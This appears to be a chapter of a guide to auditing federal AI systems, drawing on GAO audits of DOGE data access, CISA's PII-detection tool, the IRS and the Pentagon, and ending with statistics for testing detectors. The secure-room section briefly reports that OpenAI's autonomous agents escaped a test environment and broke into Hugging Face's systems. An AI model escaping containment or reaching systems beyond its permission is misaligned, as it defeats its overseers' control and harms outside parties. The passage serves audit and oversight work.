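Participants in GAO's forum wanted agencies to sign contracts that guarantee access to test results and to key information about the data and the model. They cited Canada, where the government, under a 2019 directive, keeps the right to access and test its automated decision systems, including every released version of any proprietary software component. It can use this right when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case requires it, and it must guard against unauthorised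 disclosure. Access to older versions matters because a person may appeal against a decision that one of them made.

Under Memorandum M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 rules for buying AI, agencies are to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate the AI they buy. They must also protect their rights to their own data, avoid depending on a single vendor, and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent. The memo applies to contracts put out to bid from autumn 2025, so older contracts may include none of these terms until agencies renew them.

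M-25-22 gives these rights to agencies and does not create a separate right for outside auditors. GAO and the inspectors general can still benefit because they are entitled to the agency's records. For example, if a contract requires the vendor to send the agency its test results every quarter, GAO can ask the agency for them. GAO may have no results to request if the agency never asked the vendor for any.

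The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, circulated a draft standard clause for AI in March 2026. The clause would have barred vendors from training models on government data and given the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose. A licence to use a model does not by itself include a right to examine it, so an auditor should look for separate wording on inspection and testing. That wording also has to cover the company that controls the model, because a vendor that has built its product on another firm's model, as many have, cannot promise access to it.

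### Inspecting a model without copying it

A vendor that fears leaks may still let auditors work in a secure room on its own premises or the agency's. The auditors use a computer with no outside connection, and they leave with their notes but no code or data. This protects trade secrets and patient records fairly well, but it slows the work, and the vendor may try to control much more than the copying of code and data.

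Goyal and colleagues describe an example from 2026. OpenAI's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Researchers can learn useful things under such terms, but these three could not follow an unexpected lead very far, and readers cannot tell what OpenAI removed.

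Confidentiality terms are easier to accept if they restrict what the auditor may reveal but not what the auditor examines or concludes. GAO works roughly this way with agencies. It must keep an agency's sensitive records as confidential as the agency head must, but the agency does not edit GAO's findings.

#### Cryptographic attestation

An auditor in a secure room might also wonder whether the model there is the one that the agency uses. Cryptographic attestation can answer this without anyone giving up a copy. It works in three steps:

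1. The auditors compute a hash of the model file they examined. This is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, because changing even one parameter produces a completely different string.
2. When the agency's server loads its model, a security chip computes the hash of what the server loads and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The auditors check the signature and compare the two strings. If they match, the server loaded the model that the auditors examined.

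A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a vendor prove that a secret model produced a certain result, such as its score on the auditors' test data, without revealing the model. Generating a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so proofs for large models are expensive.

Auditors can use attestation to confirm which model is running, but not how well it works. A sepsis tool that misses half its cases will still produce a matching hash. A match also doesn't show that the hospital kept the same alert threshold, that nurses respond to the alerts, or that every patient's data pass through that server. The auditors also have to trust the company that made the chip. To prevent the kind of cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second task, the server would have to sign each query together with its response, so that the developer could not present the answer to one query as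 the answer to another.

### The DOGE audit

Agencies can prevent an audit from succeeding even when there are no technical obstacles, as GAO found when it examined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal technology and make government more efficient. The order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and computer systems. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the DOGE teams inside agencies were protecting the data they could access.

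The audit covered access to data and did not assess any AI. But an auditor of an AI system would need much the same information, including records of who can use the system, what they can change in it and what training they have had.

GAO examined six agencies from March 2025 to September 2026: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Education Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It published the results on 29 September 2026 in *DOGE* (GAO, 2026).

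#### What the agencies withheld

Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, staff and finances. The systems contained personal information, and GAO could not determine whether team members could view or alter it. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not say which systems their teams could use.

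The evidence on security rules was also incomplete. GAO reports that CFPB documented a privacy briefing for six DOGE team members but security training for only four. The Education Department supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and did not answer repeated requests for the sixth. SEC showed that one member had undergone a background check in 2017 but would not confirm that the result was favourable. NOAA, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs provided nothing on this question.

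#### What the agencies objected to

Two agencies challenged GAO's authority, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO may not conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member, a committee's most senior minority-party member. The SEC took the view that only a committee or its chair may request one, according to *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), from the commentary site Bureaucracy Times.

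GAO can evaluate a programme on its own initiative, so it should not matter much that the request came from ranking members and other Democrats rather than from a committee or its chair. GAO called its authority "ample".

CFPB, SEC and the Education Department objected to GAO's request for records, citing ongoing lawsuits or the nature of the information. Education also wanted GAO to guarantee that it would keep personal information about DOGE staff confidential, Bureaucracy Times reports. CFPB said the inquiry was an undue burden and called it a "fishing expedition". GAO replied that none of this reduced its legal right to the records. It said it had routinely obtained such information for earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential, and had reached agreements with these three agencies before.

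The Small Business Administration never explained why it did not respond. After more than a year of requests, the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed in June 2026 that it would not respond or give a reason.

#### What GAO could not conclude

GAO could not say whether the six agencies had protected their data. It did not find that DOGE staff had misused or leaked anything at these agencies, but it could not rule this out.

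Two GAO reports to Congress from April 2026 show how much more GAO could establish when it had the records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO reviewed the sign-in logs for DOGE team members' accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. Some team members had never picked up the laptops they needed. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO checked 14 security controls and found that the bureau had implemented five. One DOGE team member there had not properly secured information. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau had carried out none of them by September.

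The six agencies were not unusual. MeriTalk reports that when GAO asked 25 agencies for records in a separate review of DOGE personnel, ten sent nothing or answered too late. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* found that some agencies had refused to give GAO records that they used to provide without trouble. According to the Daily Herald, a lawyer for the health department told GAO that the department's position had not changed and that it would like to "close out the engagement".

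### How GAO can compel an agency

If an agency refuses to give GAO records, the law lets GAO make a formal request, then report to the President and Congress, and finally sue. The request must state GAO's authority and its reason for wanting the records, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*. If GAO wins and the agency disobeys the court's order, the court can punish the agency for contempt under the U.S. Code.

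GAO has had little success suing for records. In 2002 GAO's head, Comptroller General David Walker, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force. The judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records, because Walker had not shown the kind of injury required to sue in federal court. GAO did not appeal. A 2017 law reaffirmed GAO's right to sue for agency records, but the judge's objection rested partly on the Constitution, which Congress cannot change with an ordinary law.

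GAO therefore relies heavily on Congress. A committee chair who wanted the DOGE records could have removed the SEC's objection by signing the request. The chair could also have held a hearing or tried to attach conditions to the agency's budget. The minority members who made the request could do none of this on their own. An agency's inspector general might have an easier time, because inspectors general are entitled to their agency's records without an outside request.

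Delaying access to an AI system can obstruct an audit almost as much as refusing access. An agency that delays for 18 months may have replaced the model by then, and even a court order would not let auditors test the old version unless someone had saved it and its logs.

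## Examining governance and data, with GAO's homeland security audit as the example

Auditors usually read the records before testing the system. The records should show who is responsible for the system and what data its developers used, and knowing both makes it easier to design a test.

GAO carried out a review of this kind at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from September 2022 to February 2024. GAO examined how the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses AI to help counter cyberattacks.

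### The tool and the two objectives

CISA runs a service that shares reports of cyberthreats with companies, other agencies and foreign partners in real time. Some reports contain personal information. For example, a company that reports a fraudulent email might include the attacker's email address and the name of the employee who received it. A 2015 law lets CISA share personal information directly related to a threat, so CISA can pass on the attacker's address but should remove the employee's name.

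Staff at first checked every report that might contain personal information, but the volume became too great for them. CISA now relies on a tool called Automated PII Detection (PII stands for personally identifiable information) to flag possible personal information in the text of each report. An analyst then confirms or rejects the flag and removes anything unrelated to the threat.

GAO assessed how far DHS had verified the accuracy of its cybersecurity AI inventory, and how far the department had followed selected practices from GAO's AI framework in managing that AI. GAO did the audit on the Comptroller General's own authority, so it did not need a request from Congress.

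### The inventory entry that was not AI

DHS published its first AI inventory in 2022. Its divisions submitted 79 use cases, and the office of its chief technology officer cut the list to 21, partly by removing sensitive systems and pure research. Two of the 21 were for cybersecurity: the detection tool and a model called Automated Scoring and Feedback, which attached a confidence score to threat reports.

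GAO planned to examine both. In July 2023, about ten months into the audit and after interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring model was not AI. They also did not understand how to remove it from the public inventory. The technology office replied that it had included the model because the model met the broad definition of AI in Executive Order 13960. The model was still in the inventory that November.

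GAO concluded that the inventory was inaccurate and traced the error to the way DHS had compiled it. The technology office relied on the divisions to decide what was AI, and on a review process for IT purchases that did not check whether they included AI. When the office asked for corrections, some divisions never answered. GAO judged the inventory against OMB's information quality rules, which are not specific to AI and require agencies to check the quality of information before they publish it.

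The evidence about DHS's process is strong, because DHS acknowledged that it did not confirm whether each entry was AI. The finding that one of the two entries GAO checked was wrong is weaker, because GAO did not check the other 19 and largely relied on CISA staff's description of the scoring model. GAO's framework describes AI broadly, so a different auditor might have left the model on the list. Even then, two DHS offices would have disagreed about a public entry, and DHS would have had no procedure for settling the disagreement.

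The audit also could not have found AI that DHS had left out, because GAO chose its systems from the inventory itself.

### How GAO rated the detection tool

With the scoring model gone, GAO had only the detection tool left to examine. It selected 11 of the framework's 31 practices for the audit. The selection had to cover all four of the framework's principles, suit an agency in the early stages of using AI, and be highly relevant to the tool. Five of the practices concerned governance, two data, three performance and one monitoring.

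The auditors collected technical specifications, workflows, descriptions of the data, test plans and strategy documents. They interviewed officials from CISA's cybersecurity division, its privacy office and the engineering group that had built the tool. They then compared the evidence with the framework's questions for each practice and chose one of five ratings:

- Fully implemented: the agency showed that it had fully or largely addressed the questions.
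- Mostly implemented: it had addressed most of them.
- Partially implemented: it had addressed at least some.
- Minimally implemented: it had addressed at least one.
- Not implemented: it had no evidence of addressing any.

| Practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly | CISA measured accuracy but not speed |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | General project rules did not mention the tool |
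| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA had consulted agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| Technical specifications | Fully | Documents linked the design to the tool's goals |
| Legal compliance | Fully | CISA had identified the laws and reviewed changes against them |
| Data sources | Not | No record of the data behind the tool |
| Data reliability | Not | Officials knew of no assessment |
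| Documentation of components | Mostly | No proof that CISA had tuned the settings |
| Documentation of the whole system | Minimally | Little evidence of testing |
| Human supervision | Fully | Written procedures for the analysts |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the wider service only |

CISA had implemented four practices fully, five to varying degrees and two not at all. GAO made eight recommendations, one about the inventory and one for each of the seven practices that fell short. DHS agreed with all eight, and GAO has since closed them as implemented.

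The ratings involve a fair amount of judgement. "At least some" and "at least one" are close in meaning, and GAO skipped some questions that did not suit the tool. One analyst justified each rating and another reviewed the justification. This catches careless reasoning, but it is a weaker check than having two people rate the evidence separately, as Kuehnert and colleagues did with vendors' disclosure forms, because the reviewer has already seen the first analyst's rating.

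### Judging governance

CISA's two main goals for the tool were to share threat reports quickly and to protect people's privacy. Its privacy office tracked measures of accuracy, such as how often the tool correctly flagged a report and sent it to an analyst. Nobody tracked whether the tool made sharing faster, even though officials said that screening would take longer without it. An auditor can find a gap like this by listing each stated goal next to the agency's measure for it, and can report any goal without a measure as a finding.

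As evidence of roles and responsibilities, the engineering group gave GAO its general project management process. The process described jobs within that group but included nothing specific to the tool, and it did not cover other offices that helped oversee the tool, such as the privacy office. CISA said it explained those duties in briefings, but briefings are weak evidence because people leave and remember things differently.

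Auditors can test whether roles are clear by interviewing each office separately and asking who may change the tool's rules, who must be told about a failure and who can switch the tool off. If the answers conflict, the agency has a problem even if its organisation chart assigns these roles clearly. Auditors can also trace one real change to the system through emails, approvals and meeting minutes. In a well-run programme, they should be able to identify who requested the change, who checked it and who approved it.

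CISA did much better on consultation and legal compliance. It had held public workshops, invited written comments and worked with the Justice Department on procedures for handling personal information. A board with members from several departments had reviewed the service for privacy problems in 2016 and again before CISA launched a new version in 2022. CISA had also carried out a privacy impact assessment and regular privacy reviews. Laws passed in 2002 and 2015 required much of this, which probably explains why CISA had the documentation. Officials could not point to any older rule that had required them to keep records on testing and data.

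In the department's defence, a senior DHS official said that it had followed its normal purchasing process, which did not require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. GAO replied that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022. DHS's 2020 AI strategy had also told its divisions to keep validating the performance of their AI. GAO's reply is persuasive for the later versions of the tool, but less so for decisions that CISA's developers made in 2015, six years before GAO published its framework.

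To examine governance, auditors need mostly ordinary documents: the system's stated goals, delegations of authority, staffing plans, risk registers, legal reviews and the minutes of whatever body oversees the system. Minutes are especially useful because they show whether the body met. A failure to meet is a warning sign, as are a risk register unchanged since launch, a named official who has left, and an oversight committee that has never rejected or delayed anything.

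### The missing data records

GAO could not find out what data CISA had used to develop the tool. Officials said the data may have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The people who had done the work had left, and CISA no longer had the data because it kept records for only three years. Officials knew of no assessment of the data's reliability by staff or contractors, but they believed the data had been good enough for the purpose.

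GAO gave CISA the lowest rating on both data practices and called their absence "particularly concerning" because poor data can affect a model's results. CISA may well have followed its retention policy correctly. If so, the policy was a bad fit for AI, because a model can stay in use for much longer than three years and auditors need the records for that whole time.

### What the audit could not show about accuracy

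A reader of GAO's report will not learn how often the tool misses personal information. The report contains no error rate of any kind.

This was partly because of the practices GAO chose. Its framework has separate practices for performance metrics and for assessing performance against them, but the 11 included neither. The three performance practices that GAO selected concern documentation and human supervision. An agency with an inaccurate tool could do well on all three if it kept good records and wrote sound instructions for its analysts.

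CISA also provided little documentation of the detection tool. It gave GAO five test reports and seven records of changes, but most concerned the wider sharing service. Only two of the reports involved the tool, and one of those tested the part of the software that analysts use for their reviews. The other contained performance results from tests that CISA ran after it had put the 2018 version into use, but it did not describe the tool's limitations or any corrections. CISA also submitted screenshots that showed faster processing after it changed some settings, but GAO could not verify that they came from an effort to tune this tool.

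One of the tool's rules shows why the missing error rate matters. To reduce analysts' workload, CISA had changed the settings so that only reports with more than one type of personal information would go to a person. It documented that changes to the screening rules had reduced false positives, or items wrongly identified as personal information. But a stricter rule for flagging usually means more misses. Suppose that 1,000 reports contain an employee's details, 600 with only a name and 400 with a name and an email address. Under the new rule, even a perfect detector would send only 400 of the 1,000 to an analyst. GAO rated human supervision as fully implemented because CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate and had written procedures for it, but that rating does not show what happened to the reports that analysts did not receive.

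To measure how often the tool missed personal information, auditors would have had to check a random sample of the reports that went out. GAO's objectives did not require this, so its omission is not a flaw in the audit. The "four of 11 practices" result rates how CISA managed the tool, not how well the tool worked. The low ratings show that CISA could not demonstrate, to GAO or to its own managers, that the tool worked well, but they do not prove that it worked badly.

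### Examining the data behind a model

GAO had almost no data records to examine at CISA. Auditors can ask much more precise questions when an agency has kept such records. The table lists what to collect and what should worry an auditor.

| Subject | Documents to collect | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Extraction logs, data-sharing agreements, contracts, version histories | Nobody can name the source; record counts do not match |
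| Reliability | Definitions of each field, error reports, earlier audits of the database | Impossible values, many blanks, a definition that changed partway through |
| Labels | Instructions to the people who labelled cases, tests of their agreement | Reviewers often disagree; the label records a past decision, not the truth |
| Variables | List of inputs, the reason for each, the date each becomes available | Inputs that staff record after the outcome; stand-ins for race or income |
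| Synthetic or filled-in data | Method used, share of records affected, results with and without them | The same method produced the training data and the test data |
| Representativeness | Profiles of the training data and of the people the system now covers | Groups, regions or recent years that barely appear |

#### Provenance

Provenance is the history of where the data came from, who changed them and why. Auditors can check it by tracing some records in the training file back to the original database, to find records that should not be there. They then look in the training file for records picked from the database, to find records that are missing.

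Auditors can also find missing data by comparing record counts. Suppose the IRS database holds 480,000 examined returns for the years used to train the tax model, but the training file has only 410,000. According to the log, the developers deleted 30,000 duplicates. That leaves 40,000 returns unaccounted for, and the auditors should find out what they have in common. If most were filed on paper, the model has learned very little about people who file that way.

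#### Reliability

Data are reliable when they are accurate, complete and valid for the purpose. Auditors can begin with simple checks for blanks, duplicates and impossible values, such as a birth date in the future. These checks miss wrong values that look plausible, so auditors also compare a sample of records with the original documents.

The data an agency uses to judge its AI need the same checks as the data it used to build the AI. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, the Treasury's tax inspector general found that the IRS collects unreliable data on its chatbots' performance, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether they work. An auditor who copied the IRS's figures into a report would have repeated the error and made it seem more credible.

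#### Labels

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "this return contained an error". Labels often come from busy people making hard judgements, and a model will learn their mistakes. Labels can also measure the wrong thing, as when the health-care model's developers used spending to represent need. In the tax model's data, only returns that someone examined have labels, so if examiners rarely looked at a certain kind of business, the data contain few examples of errors by such businesses.

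Auditors can test labels by asking two experts to judge the same cases independently. Suppose two examiners review the same 200 returns, each mark 40 as containing an error, and agree on 170, or 85 percent. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. If each had marked 20 percent of the returns at random, they would still have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

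At least one examiner marked 55 of the returns, but both examiners marked only 25 of those. Auditors should be sceptical of any claim that a model trained on such labels is 95 percent accurate, because the experts disagree on the right answers.

#### Variables

Auditors should ask why each input is in the model and when it becomes available. If the hospital's sepsis tool used "doctor has ordered antibiotics" as an input, it would probably score well on past records, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. It would be much less useful on the ward, where it would warn doctors about patients they were already treating. Developers call this problem leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome.

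Other variables are proxies for information that the agency is not allowed to use. A postal code can reveal a good deal about race and income, so removing race from a model does not necessarily remove its influence. The developers should be able to explain what a postal code adds to the predictions and how the predictions change without it.

#### Synthetic and filled-in data

Synthetic data are made-up records that resemble real ones. They can protect privacy, which makes them a sensible choice for a tool like CISA's, since training the detector would otherwise require collecting thousands of real Social Security numbers. But real data are messier. If a program generates only names like "John Smith", a detector may learn to find those and overlook names with other spellings or structures. If the same program also generates the test data, the detector will pass despite this flaw.

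CISA officials told GAO that they used synthetic data to test whether the detection function kept running. This is a reasonable way to check whether the tool has broken down, but it is poor evidence of how much personal information the tool catches in real reports.

Developers also fill in blanks in real records, which is called imputation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 benefit claims have no income recorded, and the developers enter the average of the others, $40,000. If people with irregular work are the most likely to leave the field blank, the true average for those 100 claims might be $15,000. The model would then treat some of the poorest claimants as if they had average incomes. Auditors can compare the claims with blanks to the rest on other fields, such as rent or age, to see whether the two groups look similar.

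#### Representativeness

A model can also fail because the people in its training data differ from the people it is used on. Suppose the vendor trained the sepsis tool on 5,000 patients, 6 percent of whom were over 80, but 24 percent of patients at the hospital that bought it are over 80. The training data would include 300 patients over 80. If 5 percent of them developed sepsis, the tool would have learned to recognize sepsis in that age group from 15 cases.

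Matching the proportions exactly is not always the best remedy, because rare groups may need more than their share of the training data to give the model enough examples. Auditors should therefore check the number of cases in each group as well as its percentage. A poor match is a reason to test the tool on the affected group rather than assume it fails, since a model sometimes works well on groups that are rare in its training data.

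### The IRS data audit of 2026

The IRS kept better records than CISA for one of five AI use cases. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on the IRS's data documentation for high-impact AI. According to FedScoop, that use case had documents describing its testing processes and procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

IRS programme managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had completed data quality checks, and the office in charge of the AI inventory said it had considered whether the data were fit for their purpose. TIGTA did not conclude that the IRS had skipped this work. The office had not made written procedures a priority, but it admitted that better documentation would probably improve its decisions about risk.

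This shows the difference between testimonial and documentary evidence. The checks may have been thorough, but without a record nobody can repeat them, and a new employee would not know what the previous employee had looked for. TIGTA warned that the lack of written procedures could lead to inaccurate or biased outputs, but it did not show that this had happened.

Five cases are also too few to estimate a percentage for the whole agency. If TIGTA had drawn them at random from a large number of systems, four out of five would be consistent with a true rate of missing documentation from about 28 to 99 percent. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS had 126 active use cases in June 2025, with 65 of them withheld from the public because they were sensitive or were research. Most of the 126 may not be high-impact, in which case five could be a large share of those that are. Either way, four undocumented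 systems are enough to show that the IRS had no working standard.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt a standard process for assessing data quality and document whether data are fit for use. The IRS agreed and said it had already done so.

A separate and possibly more serious finding is that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of its AI in some cases (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). After TIGTA told the agency to follow OMB's requirements, the IRS promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using. OMB's deadline had been 3 April. The IRS's own policy also calls for independent reviews of all high-impact use cases. An agency that has promised an assessment under its own rules and OMB's has little reason to object if an auditor asks to see it.

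### Auditing a whole department

GAO's DHS audit examined one tool closely. In January 2025, the department's inspector general published a much broader audit of how DHS as a whole governed its AI. The inspector general credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance, but found that it had never written a plan for carrying out its 2020 AI strategy, which GAO had used as criteria in assessing CISA. The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with them.

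The two audits complement each other fairly well. The inspector general's findings suggest that CISA's engineers had received a strategy with little instruction on how to follow it. Without that context, a reader of GAO's audit might blame the engineers for the missing records. But a department-wide audit like the inspector general's would be unlikely to reveal that a single test report concerned the wrong software.

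GAO took the wide approach itself when it audited the Defense Department's Responsible AI programme. A Senate committee had requested the review in a report. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the findings.

#### The survey of ten military organisations

From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that all ten had taken at least one step to apply the department's governance principles. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

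The answers about particular systems were less reassuring. Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

GAO cautioned that these results do not apply to the whole department. The ten cases are less than 3 percent of the use cases the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the actual total was probably higher. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves, so, as with the AI inventories, their admissions are more convincing than their assurances. For example, a respondent could say that a system will have continuous monitoring without providing a monitoring plan.

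Bot Mutiny reports that some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. An organisation without that information could not fill in most of the data table above.

#### Staff and meetings

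GAO could draw on firmer evidence for the department's central offices, because meetings and employees are easy to count. A working council has coordinated Responsible AI across the department since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council had no charter that set out its duties or how often it should meet, and still had none after meetings resumed.

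The gap had some effect. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO about problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. Joint Staff officials, for example, said they had trouble coordinating work from the department's 2022 plan. These accounts are only testimony, but they come from the people the council was supposed to help.

The office that runs the programme was also short of people. A 2023 memo had authorised ten Responsible AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but Oliverio reports that only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. According to GAO, the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees the office, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved the officer down a level, to report to the under secretary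 for research and engineering.

By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to the department's own records. GAO's figures do not establish that vacancies were the cause. The lines of effort belonged to many offices, and the department had changed its priorities in January. To show cause, an auditor would need to examine each of the 29 and find out which had stalled because positions were vacant.

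GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. As of September 2025, the department had sent GAO no new information on that recommendation. Without that definition, auditors cannot determine how many people across the department are qualified to fill the office's vacancies.

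## Testing whether the system performs

Even with perfect records, GAO could not have learned how often CISA's detection tool misses personal information. To find out, someone has to run cases with known answers through the system and count the mistakes. If the agency has already done so, auditors can check its work. Otherwise they may have to run a test themselves.

### Reviewing the agency's tests or running new ones

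GAO's framework includes procedures for running tests and for reviewing an agency's own tests. For a single component, such as a model, auditors collect the model, its code and its settings, and run test cases through it. For the whole system, they collect the agency's test methods and results, and judge whether the testing was good enough. Running test cases through a model is much easier than recreating the setting where the whole system is used, such as a benefits office.

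A review of existing test results is usually enough if the people who ran the test did not build the system, the test cases resemble the agency's current work, and the agency kept the inputs, outputs and correct answers. Auditors can then recalculate the results and recheck a random sample of the answers. A review is fairly cheap, but it cannot reveal faults that the original test could not have caught. For example, if the agency tested only typed forms, the review will not show how the system handles handwriting.

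Auditors have a stronger reason to run their own test when the agency has no usable results, when the only figures come from the vendor, when the system has changed since the last test, or when a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Establishing the correct answers is usually the main expense. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge a file, 1,000 files take about 167 hours.

Auditors can also rerun the agency's own test. If the same inputs and the same version of the model give different results, either the records are wrong or the agency has lost track of its versions. GAO wants agencies to document test plans well enough for outsiders to reproduce the results. A successful rerun only confirms that the agency reported its test correctly, because the rerun uses the same test data, including any flaws.

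### Measuring a detector's errors

In a hypothetical example, auditors test a tool that, like CISA's, looks for personal data. They run it on 10,000 records and already know which 200 contain personal data. The tool finds 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800.

| | Contains personal data | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
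| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four common metrics come from this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all records that the tool classifies correctly: (180 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000 = 94.9 percent.
- Recall is the share of records with personal data that the tool finds: 180 ÷ 200 = 90 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that the tool flags: 490 ÷ 9,800 = 5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that do contain personal data: 180 ÷ 670 = about 27 percent.

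As with the tax model, accuracy is a poor guide here, because a tool that flagged nothing would score 98 percent.

Nearly three out of four flags are false. That may be acceptable if an analyst can dismiss a false flag in a minute, but it would be hard to defend if each flag stopped someone's benefits.

Precision also depends on what share of the records contain personal data. If 2,000 of the 10,000 records did, a tool with the same recall and false-positive rate would correctly flag 1,800 and wrongly flag 400, for a precision of 82 percent. A vendor that tested on such records could truthfully advertise 82 percent, but the agency would still get 27 percent on its own records. Auditors should therefore ask what share of the vendor's test cases were positive.

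The results also depend on the threshold the agency chooses. With a lower threshold, the tool might find 196 of the 200 records but wrongly flag 1,960 others. Recall would rise to 98 percent, but precision would fall to 9 percent. At two minutes per flag, analysts would spend about 50 more hours to catch 16 more records. Auditors can't tell from any metric whether that is worthwhile, so they need to know the agency's goal, or at least have its written reason for choosing the threshold.

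### How many cases a test needs

The test of the detector used 10,000 records, but only the 200 with personal data can be used to measure recall. The margin-of-error formula used earlier for tax returns gives a 95 percent confidence interval for recall of 90 percent plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 86 to 94 percent. Auditors could report from this test that the tool falls short of a 95 percent recall goal, but not whether it meets a 90 percent goal.

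Halving the margin of error would require four times as many positive cases, which means a random sample of 40,000 records instead of 10,000. A small random sample can be nearly useless for estimating recall. Among 500 records, about ten would contain personal data, and if the tool found nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 56 percent to more than 99 percent.

Auditors need to be similarly careful when a test finds no failures. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, auditors can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

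Auditors might try to save time by checking only 300 of the 9,330 records that the detector did not flag. If they find no personal data, then by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 93 records. The detector would then have found only 180 of 273 records with personal data, a recall of 66 percent. Even if it had missed 20 of the 9,330 records, about half of all such samples would contain none of them.

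The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred reports that one company produced from the same template are closer to one trial than to 300.

### From the model to the whole system

Small losses in each component can add up. In the hospital example, suppose the sepsis tool's data feed is complete for 95 percent of patients, its model catches 90 percent of the cases it receives, and its software delivers 95 percent of alerts. If the failures are unrelated, staff receive a warning for about 81 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), even though each component might have met its own target. Auditors can measure the overall rate by following a sample of real sepsis cases from admission to alert.

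The test cases should be held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in building the model. A model can partly memorise its training examples, so its score on them is usually too high. Developers often pick the held-out cases at random, but this can leak information. If a household's 2022 return is in the training data and its nearly identical 2023 return is in the test data, the model has in effect been trained on the answer. Auditors can keep all of a household's returns in either the training data or the test data, and use test returns from a later year than any in the training data. Choosing the threshold is also part of building the model, so the test should not include cases that developers used to set it.

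Edge cases are inputs at the extremes of what the system should be able to handle, such as a patient aged 104 or a tax return with negative income. A random sample will contain few of them, so auditors usually have to seek them out or invent them. They should report these results separately, because if half of a test consists of edge cases, its average error rate won't match the rate the public experiences.

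In a stress test, auditors make the system's operating conditions worse, for example by doubling the number of records arriving per hour, blurring the scanned pages or deleting a third of the laboratory results. No system handles all of this well, but a good one should fail visibly. When results are missing, a sepsis tool that shows "insufficient data" lets a nurse know to check the patient, which is far safer than showing a low risk score without warning.

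GAO also suggests testing the system on data whose make-up differs from any it has processed before. One participant in GAO's 2020 forum doubted that existing methods could provide enough confidence to support strict requirements for robustness. Where methods fall short, GAO says, an agency could rely less on the AI, supervise it more closely or redesign it to make it easier to test. These are sensible fallbacks that auditors can recommend even when their tests are inconclusive.

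### Comparing the AI with what it replaced

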